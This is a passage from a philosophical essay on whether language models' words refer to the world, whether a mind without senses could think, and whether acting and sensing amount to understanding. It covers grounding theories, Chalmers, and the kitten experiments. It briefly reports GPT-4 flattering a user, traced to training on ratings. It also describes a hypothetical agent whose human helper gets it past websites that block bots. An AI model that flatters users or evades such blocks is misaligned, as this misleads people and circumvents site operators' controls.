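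- Relational grounding connects words to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they are talking about the same thing, for instance by asking each other to repeat or rephrase.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had it because it looked up patients' symptoms in a collection of rules about blood infections.

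They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations and leave open how any of these came to be about the world. They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

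The argument is most surprising when applied to sensorimotor grounding, because this was Harnad's own solution. Suppose a machine links the word "dog" to a stored visual pattern. The pattern is also just a set of numbers inside the machine, so something has to make it about dogs. If it is about dogs because it resembles them, then the resemblance connects the machine to the world, not the link between the word and the pattern.

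This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that adding pictures is enough. It is less effective against Harnad, who wants more than a link between a word and a stored image. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog post commenting mainly on the paper's abstract, he agreed that the problem is about reference and said that the ability to recognise and manipulate apples grounds the word "apple". That ability connects the word to the apples themselves. So the disagreement is about whether a system needs such an ability before its words can refer to anything.

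### Causes and histories

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their alternative on two conditions, which they take from philosophical theories of what makes a state of a brain, or of anything else, represent something.

The causal condition requires the state to carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system to use that information. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex become active when an edge is in front of the eyes, and other parts of the brain use this activity to find food or avoid obstacles.

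Causation alone is too weak a condition, since every effect carries information about its cause. It also leaves no room for error. Smoke without fire is not an error, but an edge-detecting neuron makes one when people look at certain drawings and see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. To explain why this counts as an error, Coelho Mollo and Millière add a selection condition: evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carried that information. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function. In the same way, the neuron has the function of detecting edges. Theories of this type are called teleosemantic, and the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) states both the causal condition and the selection condition in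 those terms.

Neither condition mentions a camera or a body. A system could in principle meet both of them with text alone.

### How a text-only model might qualify

A text-only model can meet the causal condition fairly easily. Its training text connects it causally, though indirectly, to the world, because the text comes from people who perceive things and act on them, and it carries traces of this. For example, people usually report events in the order they happened, as Caesar did in "Veni, vidi, vici", and they tend to mention together things that occur together.

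The selection condition is harder to meet, because a model that predicts the next fragment of text succeeds when it predicts the fragment correctly, regardless of the state of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière see two ways around this problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's preferred argument relies on the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a simplified version, judges read pairs of answers and pick the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the facts. The model may still make things up, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not see this as an objection, because their argument only needs a standard by which the model can be wrong.

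Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about prediction by itself. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. The Othello model described earlier seems to have done this, encoding each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". But Othello has fixed rules and few possible pieces and positions, and they claim only that prediction may produce grounded states in limited domains like this one.

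The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that prediction is what makes these models so impressive, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal stage of training determined whether their words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complex system might do remarkable things without any such states. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes reference look less important than people assumed when they began arguing about it.

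On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether a model's states are about the world depends on the model's history. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", a model whose randomly chosen starting values happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two models would answer every question the same way, but on this account only the trained model's states are about the world, at least until the Swamp LLM undergoes some training of its own. Philosophers who accept theories of this type are used to saying the same about a human being created by lightning in a swamp. Other people may well take the example as a reason to reject the theory. No test of a model's behaviour could show whether Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about the Swamp LLM.

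### Adding cameras and bodies

If history is what matters, sensors help only when they change what a system learns from. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither sensory input nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding, and support this with a series of cases.

The first version of their paper described a hypothetical model trained on lifetimes of recorded sensory and motor data, which would give it as much sensory information as any person receives. It would have plenty of sensorimotor grounding, since it could connect "football" to the look of a pitch and to the muscle signals of a kick. The recordings would also connect it causally to the world, and that connection would depend much less than text does on what people chose to write down. But none of the recorded actions would be its own, and if its only task were to predict how a recording continues, its success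 would depend on the recording, just as a text model's success at prediction depends on the text.

A model trained on lifetimes of sights and movements might qualify, though, by their own later argument about prediction. If a list of Othello moves can lead a model to represent the board, then sights and movements could surely lead one to represent balls and tables, because keeping track of objects is an excellent way to predict what a camera will record next. The safer conclusion is that the model would not qualify merely because its data were sensory.

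CLIP is a model that learns from images and their captions. It turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training pulls the lists for matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to things in the world, because training rewards only matching images with captions. Shanahan (2022) raises a related worry in *Talking About Large Language Models* about models that answer questions about pictures. When such a model labels a picture as a dog, it may be responding to a kennel, if kennels and dogs usually appear together in its training data.

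It isn't obvious that CLIP should be judged more harshly than a chatbot trained on ratings. A caption is also a person's judgement about what is there, and the person who wrote it had often seen the thing, while a rater normally sees only text. Presumably the difference is that raters are told to reward truth, but if someone captions a photograph of a sleeping dog "me on Mondays", CLIP's training treats this as the correct match.

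SayCan, a robot system from 2022, also has a body. When a user asks it to clear up a spill, a language model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. The model has no information about whether there is a sponge in the room. A separate component uses the robot's sensors to estimate how feasible each action is at that moment, and the system chooses the action with the best combined score. The language model never learns from what happens next, so its internal states stay the same even if the robot drops the sponge a hundred times. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that the body adds nothing to whatever reference the language model already had. Shanahan mentions a more generous view, on which the model's descriptions of actions are grounded because they come between perception and action. That seems reasonable for the system as a whole, but coming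 between perception and action doesn't give the language model any new way of being wrong about sponges.

Hill and colleagues' virtual agent has no physical body, but it learns the names of new objects by acting in a simulated world. If it goes to the wrong object, it has made a mistake about that object, and what it learns depends on what it does. It meets both conditions much more clearly than SayCan's language model, at least for the objects in its simulation.

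Today's vision-language-action models are harder to classify. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe them as the most interesting recent cases, on the grounds that training now preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions "that make the world come out a certain way". This may be too generous to robots that learn only from demonstrations. Their training rewards them for matching recordings of a human operator's movements. Success still influences what they learn, because the operators were trying to succeed and engineers presumably discard many of the failures, but that influence comes through people, much as it does for a text-only model. Robots that also train on the outcomes of their own attempts, as in the RECAP method, fit the description better.

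| System | What its training rewards | Verdict under the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, prediction alone | Predicting the next fragment of text | Possibly grounded in limited domains, such as board games |
| Text-only model trained on ratings of truthfulness | Answers that people judge to be true | Grounded, if the ratings follow the facts |
| Imagined model trained on recorded lives | Predicting the recordings | Not grounded just because the data are sensory; possibly through prediction |
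| CLIP | Matching images to captions | Doubtful |
| SayCan's language model | Nothing that the robot does | No more grounded than before it joined the robot |
| Hill and colleagues' virtual agent | Acting on the object that a name picks out | Grounded for objects in its simulation |
| Vision-language-action model | Reproducing demonstrations and, in some cases, succeeding at tasks | Probably grounded, most clearly where it learns from its own results |

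### Whether borrowed reference is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend indirect causal connections by pointing out that people rely on them all the time. Most people have never been near enriched uranium. They have heard or read about it from others, who learned about it from others still, in a chain that leads back to physicists who handled it. Yet when people who know of enriched uranium only in this way talk about it, their words still refer to it. On this view, a text-only model is another link in the chain.

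Harnad's answer to this sort of example was that someone who reads about uranium already knows what a metal is and what it is like for something to be heavy or hot. In *Vector Grounding?* he makes the same point about blind people who learn about colour from the sighted, and about Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. They understood what others told them because they could connect it to their own experience, which in Keller's case came largely through touch. A text-only model has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their 2026 post that such a model's complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological case.

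Harnad is right that the uranium example proves less than it may seem to. Being able to borrow the reference of any one word doesn't mean a speaker could borrow the reference of all of them at once, just as anyone can live on borrowed money for a week, but it is doubtful that everyone could do so forever.

Harnad's own argument also has a gap. He says that explanations in words must eventually end in direct contact with things. This shows that somebody must have had that contact, as the people who wrote the training data certainly did, but not that every user of the words must have had it. To reach his conclusion, he needs the further claim that words mean something *to* a speaker only if that speaker can recognise and deal with enough of the things they refer to.

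Harnad does make that claim, and his critics reject it. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that the grounding problem arises only on certain theories of meaning, and that language models don't face it if meaning comes from using words according to shared norms. In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad responds that understanding words requires being able to detect and interact with what they refer to, at least for a minimal set of words about as large as the one he found in dictionaries. Someone who shares Gubelmann's view of meaning has no reason to accept that requirement.

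Coelho Mollo and Millière can avoid this part of the dispute because they make no claim about understanding. Their example is the edge-detecting neuron, which represents edges without understanding them. One could likewise consistently hold that a text-only model's word "uranium" refers to uranium and that the model doesn't know what uranium is. They could also accept the objection Wolfgang Stegemann made in a comment on their 2026 post, that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it.

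Borrowed connections alone are not enough, even for reference. A printed dictionary is connected to the world through the same chain of testimony as a chatbot. Its word "uranium" refers to uranium because the lexicographers used it that way, and nobody thinks the dictionary itself is referring to anything. Unlike a dictionary, a chatbot produces sentences that no person wrote, so their meaning can't simply be what some author had in mind. But being new doesn't make those sentences about anything. If the chatbot differs from the dictionary in the way Coelho Mollo and Millière require, it is because the chatbot meets the selection condition, so a great deal depends on what its training selects for.

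### Whether human ratings measure a model against the world

Raters compare answers on a screen without examining the things the answers describe, and they reward what they believe. Suppose most raters wrongly believe that goldfish forget everything after a few seconds. Training would then favour the internal states that lead the model to repeat the myth. One could describe these states as failing to track the facts about goldfish, or as successfully tracking what raters approve of. Shanahan's account fits the second description, since he thinks that asking a model trained in this way a question amounts to asking which likely words "users and raters would most approve of".

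Coelho Mollo and Millière could reasonably reply that edge-detecting neurons survived because they helped animals reproduce, and we still say that they represent edges, since detecting edges is how they helped. Likewise, if a model wins approval by being right, then its being right explains why its internal states survived training. This reply works best when raters know the subject or look up the answer, because the facts then affect the rating. It works badly when they reward an answer for sounding confident or agreeable. Harnad, for example, repeatedly asked GPT-4 to stop flattering him during their conversation, and he blamed its training for the habit. The internal states that produce compliments about a user's insight probably didn't survive by tracking how insightful users are.

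So ratings seem to connect a model to the world only on some topics. For the capital of France, the truth and the raters' approval almost always coincide, and the case that the model's words refer to the world is fairly good. The case is much weaker for obscure or contested matters. Researchers could in principle investigate particular cases by finding questions that raters reliably get wrong and checking whether the model's internal states follow the facts or the raters' answers. The result would show how well this theory of reference supports the claim that a given model's words refer to the world, but it wouldn't settle which theory of reference is correct.

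Coding agents that learn from whether their programs work may be a better example than the one Coelho Mollo and Millière chose. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on human opinion, so it gives the model an independent standard of success. But this contact with the world is narrow, because a model can learn something about programs from a crash but very little about anything else.

### Learning language in a shared world

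Shanahan's caution about robots is partly independent of this question. He asks when it is appropriate to say that a machine knows or believes something, and takes no position on whether a language model's words have meaning. He thinks the answer depends on how the machine came to use language and what it can do with it. Children learn to talk while doing things with people who share their world. If two speakers disagree about whether there is milk in the fridge, they can open the door, and both can change their minds.

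A model that only predicts text can't do anything like this, and Shanahan argues that putting one inside a robot isn't enough to change that. SayCan's language model learned language from text before it was connected to a robot. The system takes instructions and describes its actions, which is a tiny part of what people do with words. He leaves open the possibility that some machine could qualify, and suggests that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that made claims about an image, checked them and then learned not to repeat the false ones.

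Vision-language-action models address one of Shanahan's complaints, because their training connects language to movement. But most of their language still comes from the web. They have learned to match instructions to actions, and few have learned a word by arguing with someone about what it applies to. How much this matters is open to dispute. Children's experience shows that a shared world is one way to acquire language, but not that it is the only way. It is still a reason to be careful about what a robot's success proves. If a robot says it can fetch a cup and then does so, its owner has good grounds for relying on it next time. Shanahan would still hesitate to say that it understood the situation, especially if fetching cups in a tidy laboratory was most of what it could do.

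## Whether a mind without senses could think

A text-only model's words might refer to things in the world even if the model never has a thought. Many sceptics think it can't have one, because it has no senses. In an address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023, Chalmers set out their argument like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
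3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

His main target is premise 2, which has a long history. Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that wasn't previously in the senses, but he, like Aristotle, was talking about human beings, and both believed that angels think without senses. To cover machines, the argument needs the stronger claim that nothing could think without having been able to sense at some time. A single possible exception would refute that claim, even if no such thinker has ever existed.

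### What counts as a sense

Chalmers finds three ideas mixed together in the word "sense". Senses bring in information from outside, they involve experiences, such as the way red looks, and they represent things in a picture-like form. Seeing a tomato normally involves all three, but they don't always occur together. Someone who imagines a tomato with their eyes closed gets no input from a real tomato, and people can perceive things without consciously experiencing them.

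If receiving any outside input counts as having a sense, a language model has one, because it receives text, and premise 1 is false. If a sense requires experience, a text-only model probably has none, but neither does a robot with a camera unless the robot is conscious. If a sense requires picture-like representation, a text-only model arguably has none, but a multimodal model may not have one either, since an image file is a string of numbers. This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to recommend adding cameras, because it isn't clear that a camera would supply a missing sense under any of these definitions.

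For premise 2, Chalmers counts anything with even one of these features as a sense, including people's senses of their own bodies. This broad definition makes his task harder, because he needs a thinker with no input, no sensory experience and no mental pictures.

### The floating man

The Persian philosopher Avicenna, or Ibn Sina, described something close to a mind without senses in the eleventh century. He asked readers to imagine a man who comes into existence suddenly and fully developed, floating in air he can't feel. A veil covers his eyes, and his limbs don't touch each other. Avicenna was confident that the man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs, a heart or a brain.

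According to Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, Avicenna's own aim was to show that a relation to a body is not part of the soul's essence, just as having equal sides is not part of what makes something a triangle. Critics often accuse him of the "masked man" fallacy. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, compares this fallacy to concluding that Peter Parker isn't Spiderman because one can be aware of Peter Parker without being aware of Spiderman. Almotahari, in *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, defends Avicenna by distinguishing knowing a person from knowing facts about them. For example, anyone who knows Stefani Germanotta knows Lady Gaga, even if they don't realise that the two are the same person.

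Chalmers doesn't need to settle this dispute over whether the floating man's awareness of himself shows that he isn't his body. He only needs the man to be thinking. Adamson and Benevich point out that Avicenna didn't argue for this, but took it as a premise that he expected an insightful reader to find obvious. The man also has working eyes behind the veil, so the thought experiment shows at most that someone can think without using their senses.

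No actual person is a better example of a mind that thinks without senses. Even Helen Keller had several working senses, and she wasn't born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks a person born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think.

Perhaps the nearest real case comes from surgery for severe epilepsy, in which surgeons disconnect a hemisphere of the brain, or a large part of one, but leave it in place with its blood supply. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, discussed whether such tissue might stay conscious with no sensory input and no way to express itself. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded ten awake children after the operation and found slow waves like those of deep sleep in the disconnected cortex. They took this as provisional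 evidence that it had little or no awareness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found that a network linked to remembering and daydreaming was still active across eight disconnected hemispheres, but they don't think this confirms awareness. Neither result is strong evidence about the senses in particular, because the operation also cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and brainstem, which help to keep it awake, and many of the patients had years of sensory input beforehand.

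### An AI that thinks only about arithmetic

Chalmers relies instead on an imaginary machine that has no inputs, outputs or imagery and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a machine seems conceivable, and Chalmers adopts the principle that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He then considers theories of the mind that might supply such a reason.

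Some psychologists and philosophers hold that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience or representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that people's abstract concepts have a sensory basis, allows that an AI's concepts might not.

Another possible obstacle is that thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. When people there think about what they call "water", they are thinking about XYZ, even if everything inside their heads is the same as in ours. The story makes a good case that thoughts about water depend on one's surroundings, but it gives no reason to believe that a solitary thinker would need surroundings to think that two plus two is four.

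Other theories hold that thinking consists partly of bodily processes, movement, or the use of tools such as notebooks. Chalmers, who co-wrote a well-known argument for the theory about tools, observes that the argument assumes some thinking happens without them. He also cites reviews that find the theories about bodies and movement much more plausible for some thinking than for all of it.

Chalmers seems right that his opponents need a claim about every kind of thought but have good evidence only about some kinds. His principle about conceivability is easier to doubt. Before anyone knew the chemistry of water, people could have imagined water without hydrogen, though that is impossible. Thinking might also have a hidden nature that involves sensing. Chalmers replies that a machine without senses would then be doing something very like thinking, which he calls "schminking", and that this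 would matter about as much. That reply is good enough for most purposes.

A harder problem is that it isn't obvious what we are conceiving of. A pocket calculator adds one and one without judging anything. If we imagine a machine that *judges* that the answer is two, we are already imagining that it has thoughts, and someone persuaded by Searle would say that we put them there ourselves. Chalmers could ask what a camera would add to the machine's grasp of "two", and it's hard to think of a good answer. So the example challenges the claim that all thought needs senses, but it doesn't prove that the machine could exist. Chalmers calls his arguments "far from conclusive".

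### What a thinker without senses could grasp

If such thinkers are possible, Chalmers sees no obstacle to their having concepts beyond arithmetic, including those of the self, thought, truth, objects and causes. One of them could think "I think, therefore I am" and wonder whether anything else exists. If it could introspect, it might notice patterns in its own thoughts and develop a small science to explain them.

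A thinker without senses could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness. Chalmers compares it to Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's character, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something new when she leaves and sees red. A thinker without senses could know the mathematical relations between colours but lack the concept Mary gains from seeing red. It could also have a theory of how bicycles stay upright without knowing how to ride one.

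A mind without senses would have trouble thinking about particular things. Without any causal connection to Barack Obama, it could only think of whoever fits a certain description. Language removes much of this difficulty. Chalmers considers a thinker that understands and produces language but has no other senses. It could think about Obama through its connection to people who write about him, just as people who have only read about uranium can think about uranium. It could also learn history and science from what people told it, though it would still only partly understand colour.

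| Subject of the thought | With no input at all | With language as the only input |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and logic | Yes | Yes |
| Itself, its own thoughts, causes in general | Yes | Yes |
| Particular people and substances, such as Obama and water | Only by description | Yes |
| Redness, pain, loudness | Only their structure | Partly; it can also rely on how others use the words |
| Riding a bicycle | Only in theory | Only in theory |
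| Space | Mathematically, but perhaps not as people perceive it | Much the same, with descriptions from people who perceive it |

People who are blind from birth give some idea of how much can be learned about the visible world through words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reviews findings that blind and sighted adults make almost identical judgements about how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. According to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and blind people can reason about causes involving colour. But *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that the two groups agree less about manufactured things whose colour serves no purpose than about bananas and stop signs. Blind people's brains also respond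 differently to "rainbow" than to "rain" or "freedom", so they don't seem to treat a rainbow as just another abstract idea. Blind people have several other senses, though, so their success doesn't show what words could do for a mind with none.

Chalmers is unsure whether a camera would complete a model's grasp of red. Software can translate an image file into text, and a powerful text-only model might process that text as well as a multimodal model processes the image. It would be odd if only the multimodal model had the concept when both received the same information in different formats. Perhaps neither model can have the concept, or perhaps pictures play a special role inside the multimodal one. Chalmers tentatively leans towards the view that the text-only model could have sensory concepts too, at least when it processes such translations. If he is right, the missing entries in the table's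 last column are due to the kind of text that models usually receive, and better text could fill some of them in.

### From possible thinkers to actual models

If Chalmers's argument works, it shows only that a model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it has no thoughts. He doesn't claim to have shown that any existing model thinks, and he doesn't address other objections, such as the claim that thought requires biology or consciousness.

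A sceptic can also defend a narrower premise, that a machine trained to predict text won't come to think unless it has senses as well. The arithmetic machine isn't a counterexample, because an imaginary designer could have given it its concepts from the start. The premise is about what a certain kind of training produces, so imagining other machines won't settle it.

Some of the current debate about whether models think has little to do with senses. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) respond to an argument that language models don't think because they aren't rational, and suggest that if the models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. Chalmers suspects that the question of whether models understand is partly about words. In his slides for a debate at New York University, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*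 (2023), he allowed that models may behave as if they understand without experiencing understanding. He answered the question of whether they *really* understand with "mu", a Zen way of rejecting the question.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend a position between Chalmers and the sceptics, although their subject is intelligence and not thought. They examine five published definitions of intelligence and conclude that an agent satisfies all of them if it has four capacities:

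- Motivation, which requires treating some states of affairs as better than others. Symbols don't come ranked, so the ranking has to be grounded in something outside them.
- Prediction, which requires no grounding, because a model can predict text from statistics alone.
- An understanding of causes, which requires acting and finding out what changed. The environment must follow consistent rules but needn't be physical.
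- Learning from experience, which requires a grounded standard of success and a way to improve. Programs that learned to play Go better than any human did this without bodies.

Ma and Narayanan use "grounding" to mean whatever gives symbols consistent meanings based on things outside the symbols, and "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because a digital agent could have all four capacities. They argue that it does require grounding, because three of the capacities need it and prediction alone doesn't satisfy any of the five definitions.

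Their example is a language model that browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. Its goal is to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or charge for small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. A human helper follows its instructions, such as transferring money or getting it past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas.

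The example makes it hard to argue that every intelligent agent needs its own camera or hands. It is weaker evidence that an agent can do without bodies altogether, because this one relies on the helper's body whenever a task on a website requires one. Whether the agent counts as disembodied also depends on the definition of embodiment. Under structural coupling, the broadest definition described earlier, it is already embodied because it and the internet change each other.

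Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because it is difficult to simulate a world that is complex and consistent enough. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, but they don't consider this intuition necessary for intelligence. An agent that sells software, for example, can manage without it.

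Their argument is compatible with Chalmers's because the arithmetic machine might think without being intelligent by their standard. It has nothing to interact with, so it couldn't learn about causes in the way they describe. They take no position on whether text alone can ground a model's words. Since they require interaction, a text-only coding agent comes closer to their standard than a multimodal model that only captions photographs.

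### Treating an input as coming from the world

*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea, which it attributes to Chalmers, that models are grounded because their text comes from people or their images come from cameras. Oved and colleagues think a mind must have sensorimotor representations, treat them as having come from outside, and try to explain them with a model of the outside world. An actual connection to the world is neither necessary nor sufficient. A brain in a vat could pass this test if it took its signals to come from a world around it. They say multimodal models fail because they don't treat their images as caused by anything outside themselves.

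This would explain why adding a camera isn't enough, but it depends on a claim about how models process images, and Oved and colleagues offer weak evidence for that claim. They cite a 2024 experiment in which language models could describe a ball or a coconut but couldn't work out how a round object would affect the stability of a structure. That suggests those models had a poor grasp of physics, but it doesn't show how a multimodal model treats an image. If a multimodal model is given a dark photograph and suggests that the flash failed, it is explaining its input by something in the world, at least in words. To maintain their view, they would need to show that nothing in the model's processing corresponds to that explanation.

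Their test also excludes the arithmetic machine, which has no sensory representations to explain. Anyone who thinks the machine could understand a proof about primes will find the test too strict for thought in general, though it may be suitable for thought about one's surroundings. Chalmers's thinker with language but no other senses comes close to passing. In his description, it notices patterns in the text it receives and forms theories about the world that produces them, but it could check those theories only by asking someone.

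## Whether acting and sensing the result amounts to understanding

A robot can check some of its theories about the world by moving, which a thinker that has only language cannot do. If it cannot see whether a cup is stuck to the table, it can push the cup and watch what happens. Some philosophers and psychologists think that this loop of acting and sensing the result matters more than the sensors do, and a few think that perceiving consists in skill at using this loop.

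### Perceiving as a skill

The best-known theory of this kind comes from the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables. The screens stop making sense and the levers no longer do what they used to. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which lever moves which part and which signals come from the cameras.

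O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve signal from the eye marks it as visual. They think the signal is visual because of how it changes when the body moves. The image shifts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward and goes blank during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. Objects also have their own contingencies. A round coin projects an ellipse when someone tilts it, which surprised one patient who was born blind and later gained sight. On this theory, seeing is exploring the world with a practical mastery of these regularities. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, describes this mastery as a kind of understanding, since a perceiver has to "understand, implicitly,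 the effects of movement on sensory stimulation".

The theory suggests a reply to Searle's story about the man inside the robot, to whom the camera's signals are meaningless digits. When an eye moves along a long straight line, its signal stays the same, even if the optic nerve scrambles the image. So anyone who can move and compare signals can learn some facts about shape, whatever code the signals are in. Searle's man only follows rules, but if he could choose which symbols to send out, he might notice that some of them always change the incoming digits in the same way and guess that he was steering a camera. But he, like the engineers, already knows what a camera is. The example shows that there are regular links between movement and signals for a machine to master, but not that mastering them would give it a mind.

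O'Regan and Noë describe a working missile guidance system as having mastery of the contingencies of tracking airplanes, because it adjusts when a left turn shifts the target's image to the right. They don't think this is enough for awareness. A driver deep in conversation steers around traffic without noticing the colour of the car ahead, much as an autopilot would. The driver becomes aware of the colour by using it in thinking, planning or talking, and O'Regan and Noë apply the same requirement to machines. That makes their theory less helpful for deciding whether feedback produces thought, because one of their conditions for awareness is that the machine can already think and plan.

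### Affordances and robots without maps

The psychologist James Gibson also tied perception to action, holding that animals perceive affordances, the uses that things offer to a creature with a particular body. An adult can use a staircase to climb, but for a crawling baby it is mainly a falling hazard. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes research by the psychologist Karen Adolph, who found that babies who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling have to learn again when they start to walk. Their knowledge of drops seems to be specific to one way of moving, which is hard to explain if they had simply learned that drops are dangerous.

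Gibson thought that being moved should be enough to reveal the same patterns as moving oneself, though moving voluntarily might help to direct attention. His wife and fellow psychologist, Eleanor Gibson, gave self-produced movement a larger role in her account of how children learn affordances.

Early robots typically built an internal model of their surroundings, used it to plan, and then moved. Rodney Brooks instead built insect-like robots from layers of simple connections between sensors and motors, with all the layers running at once. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) quotes his conclusion that it is better "to use the world as its own model". A robot that can look at a wall whenever it needs to has little use for a stored picture of it.

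These robots showed that a machine can get around a room without much that resembles thought. This is mixed evidence that feedback produces understanding. The robots coped with real surroundings, so they had some practical understanding, but Hoffmann and Pfeifer point out that purely reactive machines respond only to the present and can't learn from experience or predict what comes next. The robots couldn't work out what would have happened if they had turned the other way. Good behaviour may need even less than these robots had. Hoffmann and Pfeifer also describe a two-legged machine with no sensors, motors or electronics that walks down a gentle slope because its legs have the right weight and shape.

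### The kitten experiment

The most famous evidence that self-movement matters is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around, and a linkage transferred its movements to the other, which sat in a gondola and couldn't walk. The walls had the same pattern all the way round, so both kittens saw much the same thing.

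Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart and did not stretch out their paws as a surface approached. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to cause the movement it sees in order to learn to guide its behaviour by sight.

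To test whether riding in the gondola had made the kittens too inhibited to react to what they saw, Held's team covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the tests with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. General inhibition can't explain this, because it would have affected both eyes.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. One team suspected that the riding kittens had just paid less attention. As Bermejo and colleagues report, this team gave some immobile kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. These kittens could tell the deep side from the shallow one although they had not walked. This is good evidence that kittens can learn to do so without walking, but weaker evidence that they can learn it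 without acting, because all of them could move their heads and eyes, and some were driving.

In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) raise a different problem, which is that the riding kittens may have seen depth normally but not yet learned to use what they saw to guide their legs. Either way, they lacked a skill, so the experiment is better evidence about practical understanding than about what the kittens experienced.

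Held also had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift when they walked around, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair. More surprisingly, they didn't learn to correct for it when they steered the wheelchair themselves. So controlling their own movement wasn't enough, and they seem to have needed practice with the particular link between walking and seeing. Later studies found that people could adapt without moving at all, and by the 1970s most researchers had concluded that self-movement helps but isn't essential.

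Taking control away from a subject usually changes what the subject senses as well, so the effect of being in control is hard to isolate. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to avoid this by joining two people's hand-held devices to one sliding bar. The devices vibrated according to the distance of nearby objects. One person moved the bar and the other let it carry their hand, so both went through nearly the same movements and vibrations. They then judged which of two objects was wider. Tests on 35 pairs gave no evidence that being in control affects perception itself, although several participants said they had used strategies that didn't involve perceiving space. The experiment also tested adults who had already learned to perceive, so it provides little evidence about learning.

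With robots, researchers can study the learning directly. Suzuki, Floreano and Di Paolo, in *The Contribution of Active Body Movement to Visual Development in Evolutionary Robots*, repeated the kitten experiment with a simulated wheeled robot whose visual system developed as it moved. In one condition the robot steered itself, and in four others the experimenters set its wheel speeds. They then stopped any further learning and let the robot drive freely. It avoided walls significantly better if it had steered itself during learning.

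Steering probably helped the active robot by giving it better images to learn from, so the result supports Held less than it first appears to. The experimenters made the passive robot spin on the spot or drive in small circles, so it didn't see what the active robot saw. The learning rule adjusted the visual system using only the activity that the camera images produced, and it received no signal about who was steering. The same images from a recording should therefore have worked about as well.

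### Telling one's own effects from the world's

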